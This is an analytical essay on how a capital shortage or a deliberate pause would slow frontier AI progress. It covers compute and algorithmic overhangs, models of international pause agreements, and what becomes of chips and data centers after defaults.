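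A doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the size of that increase. Algorithms are only one part of effective compute, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Labor is only one input to better algorithms. If experimental compute matters equally, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. Ideas have also become harder to find, which brings Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic employees informally report about twelve times.

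This is good evidence against treating compute as the only limit on research. If labor had not mattered, making it several times more productive would have achieved nothing. But it is weaker evidence that AI could keep accelerating through a bust, because although METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute, compute was still growing during the year it studied. Bot Mutiny also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that would help most in judging what a shortage of chips would do.

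Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experiments account for more of the acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a sensible company buys more compute to test them. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The argument relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do. It is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can expand its experiments without making its training runs grow faster.

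Tadepalli uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With these exponents, doubling the rate takes about 3.5 times the labor if experimental compute stays the same, but only twice the labor if compute also doubles. Halving experimental compute while labor stays the same slows software progress by about 27%. In practice, labor would not stay the same, because AI now does much of it and also runs on chips. A company short of compute has to choose between running more AI researchers and running more of the experiments they propose.

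Algorithmic progress therefore still depends on money, though less strictly than Whitfill and colleagues assume. Their proportional rule is best read as an estimate for a world in which AI only assists with research. It probably overstates the effect of a shortage if AI labor keeps improving quickly, and it would not hold at all if *r* were above 1 and AI took over the research.

### Whether the compute already paid for is enough

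An AI bust would arguably slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, which kept spreading after 2000 even though investors lost fortunes. AI has improved because exponential growth in investment paid for exponential growth in compute and the number of researchers. A bust would interrupt that growth even if every existing chip kept running. Many other technologies depend far less on ever-rising spending. In 2017, for example, Apple held more than $250 billion in cash but had no good way of investing it to make phones improve faster.

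One argument against expecting a slowdown is that the next stretch of growth has already been paid for, and that better models may bring investors back before a cut in investment now reduces the supply of chips. The largest builders also have steady income from advertising, shopping and cloud services, so a stock-market crash would not necessarily stop them.

The reply looks right for 2027, since much of the equipment is on order or under construction. It is weaker for 2028 and after, because much of the capacity that companies have contracted for, such as SB Energy's, has no funding yet. The builders' steady income also offers less protection now that they borrow so much.

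The disagreement then depends on what AI can do by 2028. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. If anything close to that happens, the compute already funded is enough, and a bust that reduced supply in 2028 would come too late to slow the most dangerous period. If AI research still needs a growing supply of chips in 2028, progress would be slower every year until somebody built the missing campuses.

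### From a few weeks to several years

In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a temporary shortage that causes a one-time loss of compute delays progress by the time compute takes to grow back to the level it would have reached. If R&D compute grows 4.5-fold a year, recovering from a loss of one-eighth takes about a month, and recovering from a loss of half takes five or six months. A lasting drop in the growth rate causes a much longer delay, because compute falls further behind its original path every year.

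| What happens to R&D compute | Delay | What the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Developers lose an eighth of what they expected, then growth resumes | About 1 month | Lenders return quickly, and growth goes back to 4.5-fold a year |
| Developers lose half, then growth resumes | 5 to 6 months | The same, after a much deeper cut |
| Growth halves for two years, then recovers | About 1 year | Developers do not catch up afterward by growing faster than before |
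| Growth slows for good from about 2028 | 4 years for month-long tasks at 50% reliability, 7 years at 80% | The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues: the old seven-month trend, and no self-sustaining software progress |
| Growth slows only after AI research has become self-sustaining | Little or none | *r* is above 1, and AI takes over the research before the shortage begins |

As of early December 2026, the pullback belongs near the top of the table. The forecast cut in neocloud spending equals about an eighth of what hyperscalers expect to spend in 2027, and even if it reduced R&D spending by the same proportion, it would delay capabilities by about a month. A year's delay would require a much deeper shortage that lasted for years and forced hyperscalers to cut back too. Once funding returned, developers could shorten any of these delays by using methods that had accumulated during the shortage.

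A deliberate policy would also have to cut research compute deeply. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers move compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. It estimates that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement that Davidson describes, by about a year. In the paper's example of a company's accounts, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, so the cap would cut that company's research compute by more than three quarters. The arithmetic behind the table also gives a delay of about a year for a cut that size, although it leaves out the intelligence explosion. To match the cap, a shortage of capital would have to take away as much research compute from every leading developer. But a developer that was short of chips could protect its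 research by serving fewer customers, for as long as it could do without their money.

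## What builds up during a slowdown: unused chips and unused methods

Some of the progress that a slowdown prevents can happen later, using chips or methods that built up in the meantime. A deliberate pause tends to leave a hardware overhang of unused chips, because it restricts research but lets companies keep adding chips. A shortage of capital stops them from adding chips while researchers keep developing methods, so it tends to leave an algorithmic overhang of unused methods.

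The chips in a hardware overhang don't have to be idle. Even if a company used them to serve customers throughout the pause, as in the simplest version from AI Futures, it could switch them to training on the day the rule lapsed.

### Two years of each kind of slowdown

Suppose that compute doubles every six months and that algorithms become six times as efficient every year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Over two years without a slowdown, compute grows 16-fold (four doublings) and algorithmic efficiency grows 36-fold (6 × 6), so effective compute grows 576-fold (16 × 36).

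Now suppose a pause stops all capability research for those two years while companies keep installing chips. Methods don't improve, but at the restart a developer has 16 times as much compute to train with. Effective compute normally grows 24-fold a year, so a 16-fold gain equals about ten and a half months of ordinary progress. The developer recovers a little under half of the lost time, and could do so in a single training run.

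If a bust freezes the stock of chips but doesn't slow research, better methods raise effective compute 36-fold over two years, equivalent to about thirteen and a half months of ordinary progress. If scarce compute halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the yearly gain falls from 6-fold to about 2.4-fold (the square root of 6). The two-year gain is then 6-fold, or about seven months of ordinary progress.

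| What happens for two years | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 16× | 36× | 576× |
| Pause on capability research, chip building continues | 16× | 1× | 16× |
| Same pause, compute grows at half its usual rate | 4× | 1× | 4× |
| Same pause, new chips only replace old ones | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| Ban on large training runs only, research continues | 16× | 36× | Up to 576× |
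| Bust, research continues at full speed | 1× | 36× | 36× |
| Bust, research at half speed | 1× | 6× | 6× |

A ban that covers only large training runs enlarges the jump in AI capabilities when it ends, because unused chips and methods accumulate while it lasts. Limiting chip production as well can shrink the jump or remove it.

All of these inputs are illustrative. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 11-fold in two years. It also assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or grows 9-fold in two years. A real bust would not freeze the chip stock on a given day, because companies have chips on order. The assumption that research would run at half speed is also a guess. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress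 keeps slowing for as long as experimental compute stays flat.

### How much of the 36-fold gain would wait for new chips

The 16-fold and 36-fold figures measure different things. In a pause, none of the gain is used until the restart. In a bust, a developer can use a new method in its next training run on the chips it already has. Capabilities would then improve throughout the bust, and only methods that need more chips than anyone owns would go unused. So 36-fold is the most that better methods could contribute, and the overhang at the end could be much smaller.

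Its size depends on how many of the new methods help mainly in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that developers at the compute frontier have gained tens of thousands of times in efficiency, and smaller ones far less. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this with the formula

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

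where *C* is capability, *A* algorithmic efficiency and *T* training compute. The term min(*A*, *T*) is whichever of the two is smaller, so better algorithms help only up to the level that compute can support. Set both to 1 at the start of a two-year bust. Algorithmic efficiency rises to 36, but capability stays at 1 because compute has not moved. Once compute reaches 16, capability reaches 256, exactly where two years of ordinary growth would have put it.

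In this extreme case, all of the algorithmic progress made during a bust goes unused until developers build the chips it needs. An overnight jump is therefore unlikely, but each new data center would add more capability than it would have before the bust.

Two further effects would make the overhang smaller. Gundlach and colleagues point out that methods that work very well at large scale can look modest in small tests, so researchers short of compute may never recognize them. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers found so many large-scale methods because growing compute gave them reason to look. If so, during a bust they would look for methods that suit the chips they have, which would leave a smaller overhang afterward but produce more progress during the bust.

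### When the delay comes

Chips that pile up during a pause do more than allow one large training run. They also speed up the research that follows. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the year and a half in AI Futures' example, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts, and calls it the "takeoff period". The pace of progress is

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × √(research compute)

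where *F* measures capability from 0 to 1 and *φ*(*F*) is how productive research is with models of that capability. Productivity rises tenfold over the period, because better models help with research. At full speed, the second half of the capability scale takes only the last three of the 18 months.

If a two-year pause begins on the first day of the takeoff, developers restart with 16 times the compute, which makes research four times as fast. By this equation the takeoff then lasts about six and a half months, and the second half of the scale takes about six weeks.

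Gan does not model a bust, but the same equation can describe one if we assume that compute stays flat for two years and then grows again at its old rate. Developers are then about halfway up the scale when the bust ends, and the second half takes a little over six months. The takeoff ends around month 30 with either a pause or a bust, roughly a year late. With the pause, the delay comes before the first step and developers then go through the most dangerous stretch at twice the usual speed, whereas with the bust that stretch takes twice as long as usual.

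A bust does better than a pause on this point, since AI Futures want most of the delay to come late in the takeoff. But a bust that ended before the takeoff began would not slow the takeoff itself. A pause can also end with a limit on research compute. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), considers a developer that restarts with only the research compute it would have had without the pause and keeps using the rest to serve customers. The developer's takeoff lasts the usual 18 months, and the extra chips cause no jump as long as someone enforces the limit.

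### How growing compute wears out an agreement

The main subject of *Agreements Have a Clock* is a pause agreed between two rival countries, one of them six months behind the other. The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas and methods that spread from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + *δ* × (gap between the two)

Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap between leader and follower each month. At first it supplies 81% of the follower's progress, but it fades as the gap narrows because less remains to copy. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a steady speed, the follower needs ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months to catch up, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops and *δ* is the monthly rate of diffusion. Because diffusion fades, a six-month lead can take longer than six months to erase.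 Gan fits the model so that erasing a six-month lead takes 12 months, in line with AI Futures' estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

When both countries pause, the capability gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. A follower that starts a secret program two years into the agreement has the same capability as on the first day but 16 times the compute. It catches up in 5.74 months, compared with 12 months if it starts on the first day and 8.61 if it starts after one year. The leader therefore has less time to respond to cheating as the pause goes on.

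Gan then asks when the agreement stops being worth keeping. In the paper's example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. Inspectors discover a secret program at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. If they discover it before the cheater catches up, the other country restarts and both return to the open race. Over a window of *w* months, the chance of discovery is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), and cheating stops being worthwhile once *m* × *w* reaches ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. At that point the chance of being caught is only 32%, which is enough because the cheater would lose more than twice as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding.

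As the window shrinks, inspections have to become more frequent. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with racing, so at a price of 27 for each unit of *m*, neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The window must therefore last at least 0.383 ÷ (1.5/27), or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9, and from then on inspections strict enough to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth.

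The direction of this result is more reliable than the date. Gan says no evidence guides the national values, and modest changes shift the limit substantially. Halving the cost of inspections lets the agreement last through month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. A two-month delay in restarting cuts the limit to month 10.9, and requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends it to month 25.5. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the baseline inspection cost. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, even though the leader in Gan's model still reaches the end of the takeoff first.

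If compute grows faster, doubling every three months, the limit arrives earlier, at month 10.9. The main text gives no limit for slower growth. The closest case it covers is one in which the leader pauses alone and the follower's research capacity grows at half the usual rate, which lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3.

A bust during an agreement would be a stronger version of that case. With compute held flat from the start, Gan's follower equation gives a catch-up time of about 15 months. If the bust began a year into the agreement, the catch-up time would be about 10 months. In both cases it would stop falling, and since both figures exceed 6.89 months, the agreement would not run out for this reason while the bust lasted. But this requires the follower's compute to stop growing. If only the leader's lenders pulled back, the follower would keep adding chips and the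 catch-up time would keep falling. After a bust that did stop the follower, the catch-up time would start falling again when capital returned to the follower's chip builders.

### Whether overhangs cause sudden jumps

Some people worried about AI once cited hardware overhang as a reason to develop AI quickly. They argued that if the most advanced models always needed most of the world's computing hardware, no single breakthrough could suddenly fill that hardware with thousands of powerful AIs. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) recounts this argument and rejects it on the grounds that racing would be suicidal while humanity is so far from solving alignment.

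In the 2023 debate over pausing AI, overhang became an objection to stopping. Stein-Perlman (2023), in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, argued that a limit on training leads to a burst of progress only if two things are true. First, the limit must end suddenly or companies must get around it. Second, developers must be able to catch up to where they would have been, instead of resuming at the old pace from where they stopped. Stein-Perlman expected them to catch up only partly. Developers learn from each training run how to make the next one larger, and a pause deprives them of that practice as well as revenue, investment and staff. Stein-Perlman also noted that the overhang argument does not apply to policies that make compute more expensive. A bust, though not a policy, also makes new chips more expensive to fund.

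*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that overhang makes a pause harmful from the claim that it makes a pause less helpful than it looks, which people often confuse. The two-year example supports the second claim, since the developer recovers almost half of the lost time. To support the first, one would also have to show that the burst at the end does more harm than the delay does good. The post also treats the chip shortage of the time as strong evidence against a sharp jump after a pause. A reply to the post draws the opposite conclusion, because if each new generation of chips is four times as good as the last, a billion dollars buys 64 times as much computing after three generations.

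That calculation assumes chip makers would keep investing at the same rate while their biggest customers paused. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) casts doubt on this, because AI is one of the main markets for such chips. This objection is weaker for AI Futures' version of a pause, in which AI companies would still want chips to serve their own customers, and stronger for a bust, when chip makers lose orders directly.

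The AI Impacts survey is the main attempt to answer the question with historical evidence. It examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external interrupted a steady trend and progress then sped up to catch up. It found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which nobody broke between 1939 and 1947 and which rose little until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once racing teams could get them, the record rose sharply for two years, though not quite to its old trend. Progress in optical cables also paused and rebounded, but for internal technical reasons.

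The survey suggests that catch-up is rare partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, biologists agreed to a temporary halt on recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced it. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may be slow to return. AI Impacts concluded that overhang is plausible but should not be the default expectation.

This is reasonable evidence that bans rarely end cleanly, but weaker evidence about what happens if one does, because few technologies have had a key input that grew fourfold a year while the technology itself stood still. The LessWrong discussion of the survey includes a partial counterexample. Between the world wars, countries built few naval ships but kept improving aircraft, and the United States Navy seems to have caught up rapidly afterward, though most other great powers did not.

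A jump doesn't necessarily make things worse, either. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because developers spend less time at each later, more dangerous level. This result holds only if the danger of each advance grows no faster than its speed. If people and institutions cope much worse with rapid change than slow change, catching up quickly could add risk.

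The dispute resumed in 2026 over Plan A, AI Futures' proposal for a deal between the United States and China that would hold back software while compute kept growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures itself estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast. From this, Forethought calculates that an explosion beginning after the deal collapsed would run 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040, when a year's progress could take as little as a day. Nobody has tested AI Futures' estimate over anything close to a 10,000-fold increase in compute. With Gan's square root, the speedups would be 10-fold and 100-fold, which would still compress a year's progress into a few days by 2040. More companies and countries would also have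 enough compute to try to start an intelligence explosion. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord similarly worries that a moratorium could leave many competitors just below the threshold, ready to race.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, accepts the danger but still defends building more compute. It argues that extra compute would let developers use safer but less efficient methods, and that inspectors can keep chips away from secret projects more easily than ideas. Under the plan, each country would put its new data centers where the other could easily attack them, in case the deal broke down. The owner would then destroy them before losing them. Another co-author estimates about a 50% chance that such a deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, so much depends on this safeguard working.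 Forethought doubts that it would, because a government that punished cheating this way would lose its own data centers too.

Forethought leans toward the reverse policy of banning new compute and chip factories and letting capabilities rise slowly through software. It admits that progress through software is probably harder to make safe and more likely to leak. But governments could add chips later if they had to, whereas few would agree to destroy chips that were earning money. A severe bust would achieve the first part of this policy without a treaty, by stopping most new construction, but no one would be limiting how fast software improved.

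## What happens to data centers and chips after a bust

A bust would stop much new construction, but the chips already running would keep working after the companies that bought them failed. New owners would pay far less for the chips, so they could profit from renting them out at prices that had bankrupted the first owners. The chips would be what economists call stranded assets, property that cannot earn back what its owner spent. Their effect on safety depends on who ends up using them.

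### Who can claim what in a default

Suppose a neocloud rents a building, fills it with chips bought on credit, leases the computing power to an AI developer, and then misses a loan payment.

The company that lent against the chips has first claim on them. Whether it can also pursue the neocloud for any shortfall depends on the loan. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two CoreWeave loans that differ on this point. An $8.5 billion loan relies on a contract with Meta, and its lenders have no claim on the rest of CoreWeave, with some exceptions. CoreWeave itself guarantees the other loan, which is for $2.6 billion and covers 70% of the cost of the chips.

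Lenders can rent out the chips instead of selling them. When xAI borrowed $5 billion in 2025, its lenders obtained the right to take over its Colossus cluster of 200,000 chips and rent it out until they had recovered their money. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, doubts that lenders would want to do this. About 9% of such chips fail each year, or about five a day in a cluster of 20,000, and the engineers who know how to keep the cluster running may leave when the company fails. Lenders therefore have good reason to keep the business going under new terms or a new owner. Kulp (2026), in *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, quotes an expert who expects a "typical restructuring" with little effect on customers.

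A data center's building often belongs to a separate company with its own lenders, as at Meta's Louisiana data center. If the tenant leaves, the owner still has a site with electricity, which may be worth more than the chips. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) argues that lenders will recover the most from power connections, because the median US power project completed in 2025 took 61 months to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. That figure is for power plants, so the wait for a data center may differ, but electricity is clearly scarce. *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Nvidia equipment is arriving at Amazon sites that have no power for it.

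A new owner also wants the customer contract if it binds the customer to stay. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month for computing once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, but after early 2027 it can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Google pays $920 million a month under an agreement that runs to June 2029, and a lender might reasonably prefer that contract even though it is smaller.

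A bust is most likely to stall projects that are still unfinished, because they have no rental income to attract a buyer. They can also lose their customer before they open. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Microsoft cancelled a British data center project with Nscale in October. A developer that loses its customer may still have land and perhaps a place in the queue for power, and it can wait for another tenant if it can afford to.

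### How quickly chips lose value

Accountants depreciate a chip by spreading its cost over the years they expect it to be useful. A $1 billion cluster costs its owner $250 million a year on paper if it is expected to last four years and $167 million if it is expected to last six, though the cash spent is the same. CoreWeave assumes six years, and Nebius moved from four to five in January 2026. A buyer in a bankruptcy sale cares only about the rent the chips can still earn.

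The rent for AI chips can fall quickly. Feeley cites an index from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which the hourly rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, fell about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. If resale prices fell as much, a $1 billion cluster would be worth $430 million after two years. An owner who had borrowed $700 million against it could then owe more than the cluster was worth.

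But Feeley's comparison leaves out repayments. The chip loans that Cape Fear Advisors describes, where the borrower itself is liable for the debt, run for about four and a half years. An owner who repaid $700 million evenly over that time would owe about $389 million after two years, less than the chips were worth. Owners who put off repaying and counted on a new loan face a greater risk.

Rents also recovered in 2026, because companies that could not get the newest chips rented older ones. An H100 cost $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month, according to the computing trading platform Ornn (cited in 정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). Measures of these rents differ, however. In mid-October, the H100 rate was $2.74 in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74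 an Hour*, 2026).

In November the market for newer chips weakened. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, from at least $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, the successor to the H100, and that SpaceX was offering them to others for early 2027 at about $5. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) relays both findings, along with Ornn figures that show the H200's rent at $6.53, down 16% from its November peak. Elon Musk, who is selling this capacity, replied that Anthropic would very probably rent more, and that average rents were rising because large, tightly connected clusters had become more expensive (*Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, EconoTimes, 2026).

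There are other signs that some companies ordered too much. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports brokers' accounts of startups quietly subletting servers, including one that earns tens of millions of dollars a month. Still, the market was cooling and far from a bust. Even after its fall, the H200's rental price was 43% higher than the $4.56 charged eleven weeks before, in early September.

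Some chips also stay useful for longer than companies assume in their accounts. CoreWeave has rented out A100s, which date from 2020, under contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep older chips in demand because the models are cheap to serve. But a shortage of new chips has also helped keep rents on old ones from falling. In a bust the shortage would end, and the oldest chips would probably lose customers first, since they use more electricity for the same work. Today's rents are therefore a poor guide to what a used cluster would sell for in a bust.

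### The same cluster at 30% of the price

Suppose a neocloud pays $1 billion for a cluster of 20,000 chips and sells 80% of their hours, or about 140 million hours a year. Electricity, space and staff cost $1 for each hour sold. To recover its money over five years with a 10% yearly return, the neocloud needs $264 million a year on top of running costs, by the loan formula used earlier.

After two years the rent drops to $2.20 and the neocloud defaults. A buyer pays $300 million for the cluster. The buyer expects only three more years of use and wants a 15% return because the purchase is risky.

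| | First owner | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $1 billion | $300 million |
| Yearly cost of capital and recovery of the price | $264 million | $131 million |
| Yearly running costs | $140 million | $140 million |
| Rent needed to break even | $2.88 an hour | $1.94 an hour |
| Result at $2.20 an hour | $96 million short each year | $37 million a year more than required |

The chips are unchanged, but the previous owner and its lenders have absorbed a $700 million loss, so the buyer can charge less. The sale would return about 77 cents on the dollar to the lenders if they were still owed $389 million, or about 43 cents if the neocloud had repaid none of its $700 million loan.

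If rent fell below $1.94, the second owner would not earn its return and might also have to sell, at a still lower price. But an owner has no reason to switch the chips off unless rent drops below the $1 running cost or it wants the electricity for better chips. Many owners could therefore default while almost all of the industry's compute kept running.

Cheap old chips would discourage new construction, though. If a new cluster cost as much as the first owner paid, nobody would build one at a market price of $2.20, even if lenders were willing again. This deterrent would weaken as chips improved, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

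### Fiber, mining cards and useful bubbles

Optimists about busts usually point to the fiber-optic cable that telecom companies laid in the late 1990s. Global Crossing spent more than $15 billion on its network. Feeley notes that after the company went bankrupt, its debts and preferred stock were cut from about $11 billion to $200 million, and ST Telemedia, a company linked to the Singaporean state, bought 61.5% of it for $250 million in December 2003. That price valued the company, including its remaining debt, at around $600 million, or about 4% of the cost of the network. The cables carried traffic for years afterward.

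Unused fiber stays usable in the ground for decades, and engineers can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. An AI cluster left idle for five years loses most of its useful life as newer chips overtake it. As a rule of thumb, computing equipment makes up three quarters of a data center's cost, so at most the remaining quarter lasts the way fiber does.

After the cryptocurrency crashes of 2018 and 2022, miners sold their graphics cards cheaply, and many ended up in gamers' computers. Those cards are similar in design to AI chips, but the newest AI chips come in racks that need liquid cooling, special networking and far more electricity than a house can supply. Most would have to stay in data centers, so their buyers would be companies and states with access to enough electricity.

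In the 2024 book *Boom*, investors Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue that some bubbles speed up technology. They contrast the dot-com bubble, which left something useful behind, with the housing bubble that ended in 2008. In their view, a good bubble gets investors to fund many related projects at once that would each look foolish alone. Wilkins, in *Tech Billionaires Are Quietly Rooting for AI Bubble to Collapse*, summarizes reporting from The Atlantic on how popular the idea has become in the technology industry. Jeff Bezos has said that society benefits from a bubble's inventions once the winners are clear. Sam Altman expects AI to benefit the economy hugely even if investors lose a phenomenal amount of money.

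This theory may be right about AI, even though investors in the industry have an obvious reason to like it, because trained engineers, powered sites and better methods would all survive a bust. But it is also an argument against relying on a bust for safety. If bubbles leave technology further ahead than patient investment would have, a boom followed by a bust may bring dangerous models sooner than slower growth throughout.

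### Who would buy

Feeley expects hyperscalers, other companies with good credit and state funds to buy powered sites at a fraction of what they cost. He quotes Musk's prediction of "guppy-level death and consolidation" for more than 200 neoclouds. If hyperscalers bought most of these neoclouds, inspectors could check a handful of owners instead of hundreds, which would make a limit on research compute much easier to enforce. But hyperscalers such as Google and Meta also train models, so without such a limit they could use the cheap chips to compete in the AI race. A few very large owners could also lobby more effectively against the limit.

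Frontier developers are the buyers most likely to cancel out the slowdown. Data centers can pass from one developer to another even without a bankruptcy. SpaceX struggled to connect its Colossus 1 data center to its other sites and rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). In the example above, when the rent fell from $2.88 to $2.20, a developer that still had money could rent 31% more computing with the same budget, which would make up for some of the data centers that nobody built.

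Startups would get access to equipment that few of them can afford now. Most would use it to serve customers or adapt existing models, which adds little danger. But access could also spread to clusters big enough for large training runs, such as the 50,000 H200s that SpaceX is offering. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, the cluster would complete 10^26 operations in about 58 days, and the rent would be about $350 million. By Kaplan's account, Anthropic used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. A renter without Anthropic's methods, data and experiments would get a much weaker model. Even so, cheap clusters would let more groups attempt large training runs, and a regulator would have more runs to find.

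The effect of foreign buyers depends more on who uses the chips than on who owns them. A state fund that bought an American data center campus for the rental income would still have to obey American law and could not move the power connection abroad. The chips are easier to move, and a government that acquired them for its own program could put them outside any agreement. Foreign customers can also use chips without buying them, by renting computing remotely. Parekh suggests that new curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia may free up chips for American developers, which would reduce one risk and give the leading companies more compute.

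Universities look like the safest buyers of a failed company's cluster, because researchers outside AI companies often lack the compute to study large models. But universities are also the least able to run one. They could more easily rent part of a working cluster or use one that a government runs for them.

### A public cloud, and who gets rescued

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026), a report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes that Congress prepare to buy failed data centers. Some could be sold in court-ordered auctions, and Congress could authorize the national laboratories and state computing centers to bid. The machines would become a public cloud, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot program that gives researchers computing time. Ramzanali warns officials against bidding up prices, because the assets are valuable to the public mainly because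 they are cheap.

The proposal is part of a larger plan to reduce the power of technology companies. The plan includes a rule separating AI development from data center ownership, modeled on the Glass-Steagall Act, which once separated commercial and investment banking. This rule could stop hyperscalers that build models from buying bankrupt competitors' sites in a fire sale. Ramzanali is concerned with economic harm, though, and a public cloud would help safety only if its managers reserved computing time for safety research and screened out dangerous projects; otherwise it would be another source of cheap compute. A government would also need to buy quickly, since a long auction could use up much of the chips' remaining life.

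Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies or their lenders, and wants any financial relief to come with a public benefit, such as a government stake. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief expressed hope that the federal government might guarantee financing for chips and data centers. OpenAI's leaders backed away from the remark, Altman said the company did not want a rescue if it failed, and the White House disavowed the idea.

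Governments already support construction in other ways. An executive order from President Trump encourages agencies to offer data center projects loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives, and about 40 states subsidize them. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that a bailout has in effect already begun. Feeley expects that some public body will eventually decide a powered campus is too strategically important to shut down. Promises not to rescue anyone are also harder to keep during a crisis. In 2008, for example, the US government provided trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and purchases.

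A bailout would keep chips with their first owners and could keep construction going, so it would undo part of the slowdown. It would also give the government unusual leverage, because a company that needs public money to survive could not easily refuse outside testing or a limit on research compute. Ramzanali wants lawmakers to debate their terms before the next crash, noting that Congress wrote its reforms after 2008 in a hurry, and safety conditions would also need to be prepared in advance.

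## Who slows first when money is short, and who under an agreement

A shortage of capital would slow neoclouds first, then OpenAI, then Anthropic and xAI, and Google last. A pause on the most capable models would probably start with Anthropic, which raised more than $100 billion in November. An American credit squeeze would affect Chinese developers mostly indirectly, but their best models are now close enough to the frontier that a pause would have to cover them too.

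### The order in which money would run out

In the three months to early December, credit spreads on bonds rose far more for companies that rely on future revenue than for those that rely on existing earnings. The typical spread rose by 15 basis points for Alphabet and its closest peers, by 30 for chipmakers, The News International reports, and by 557 for neoclouds such as CoreWeave, whose yields reached about 17.5%, according to CFi.CN. If lenders asked for the same increases on new debt, borrowing $10 billion would cost Alphabet an extra $15 million a year and a neocloud an extra $557 million.

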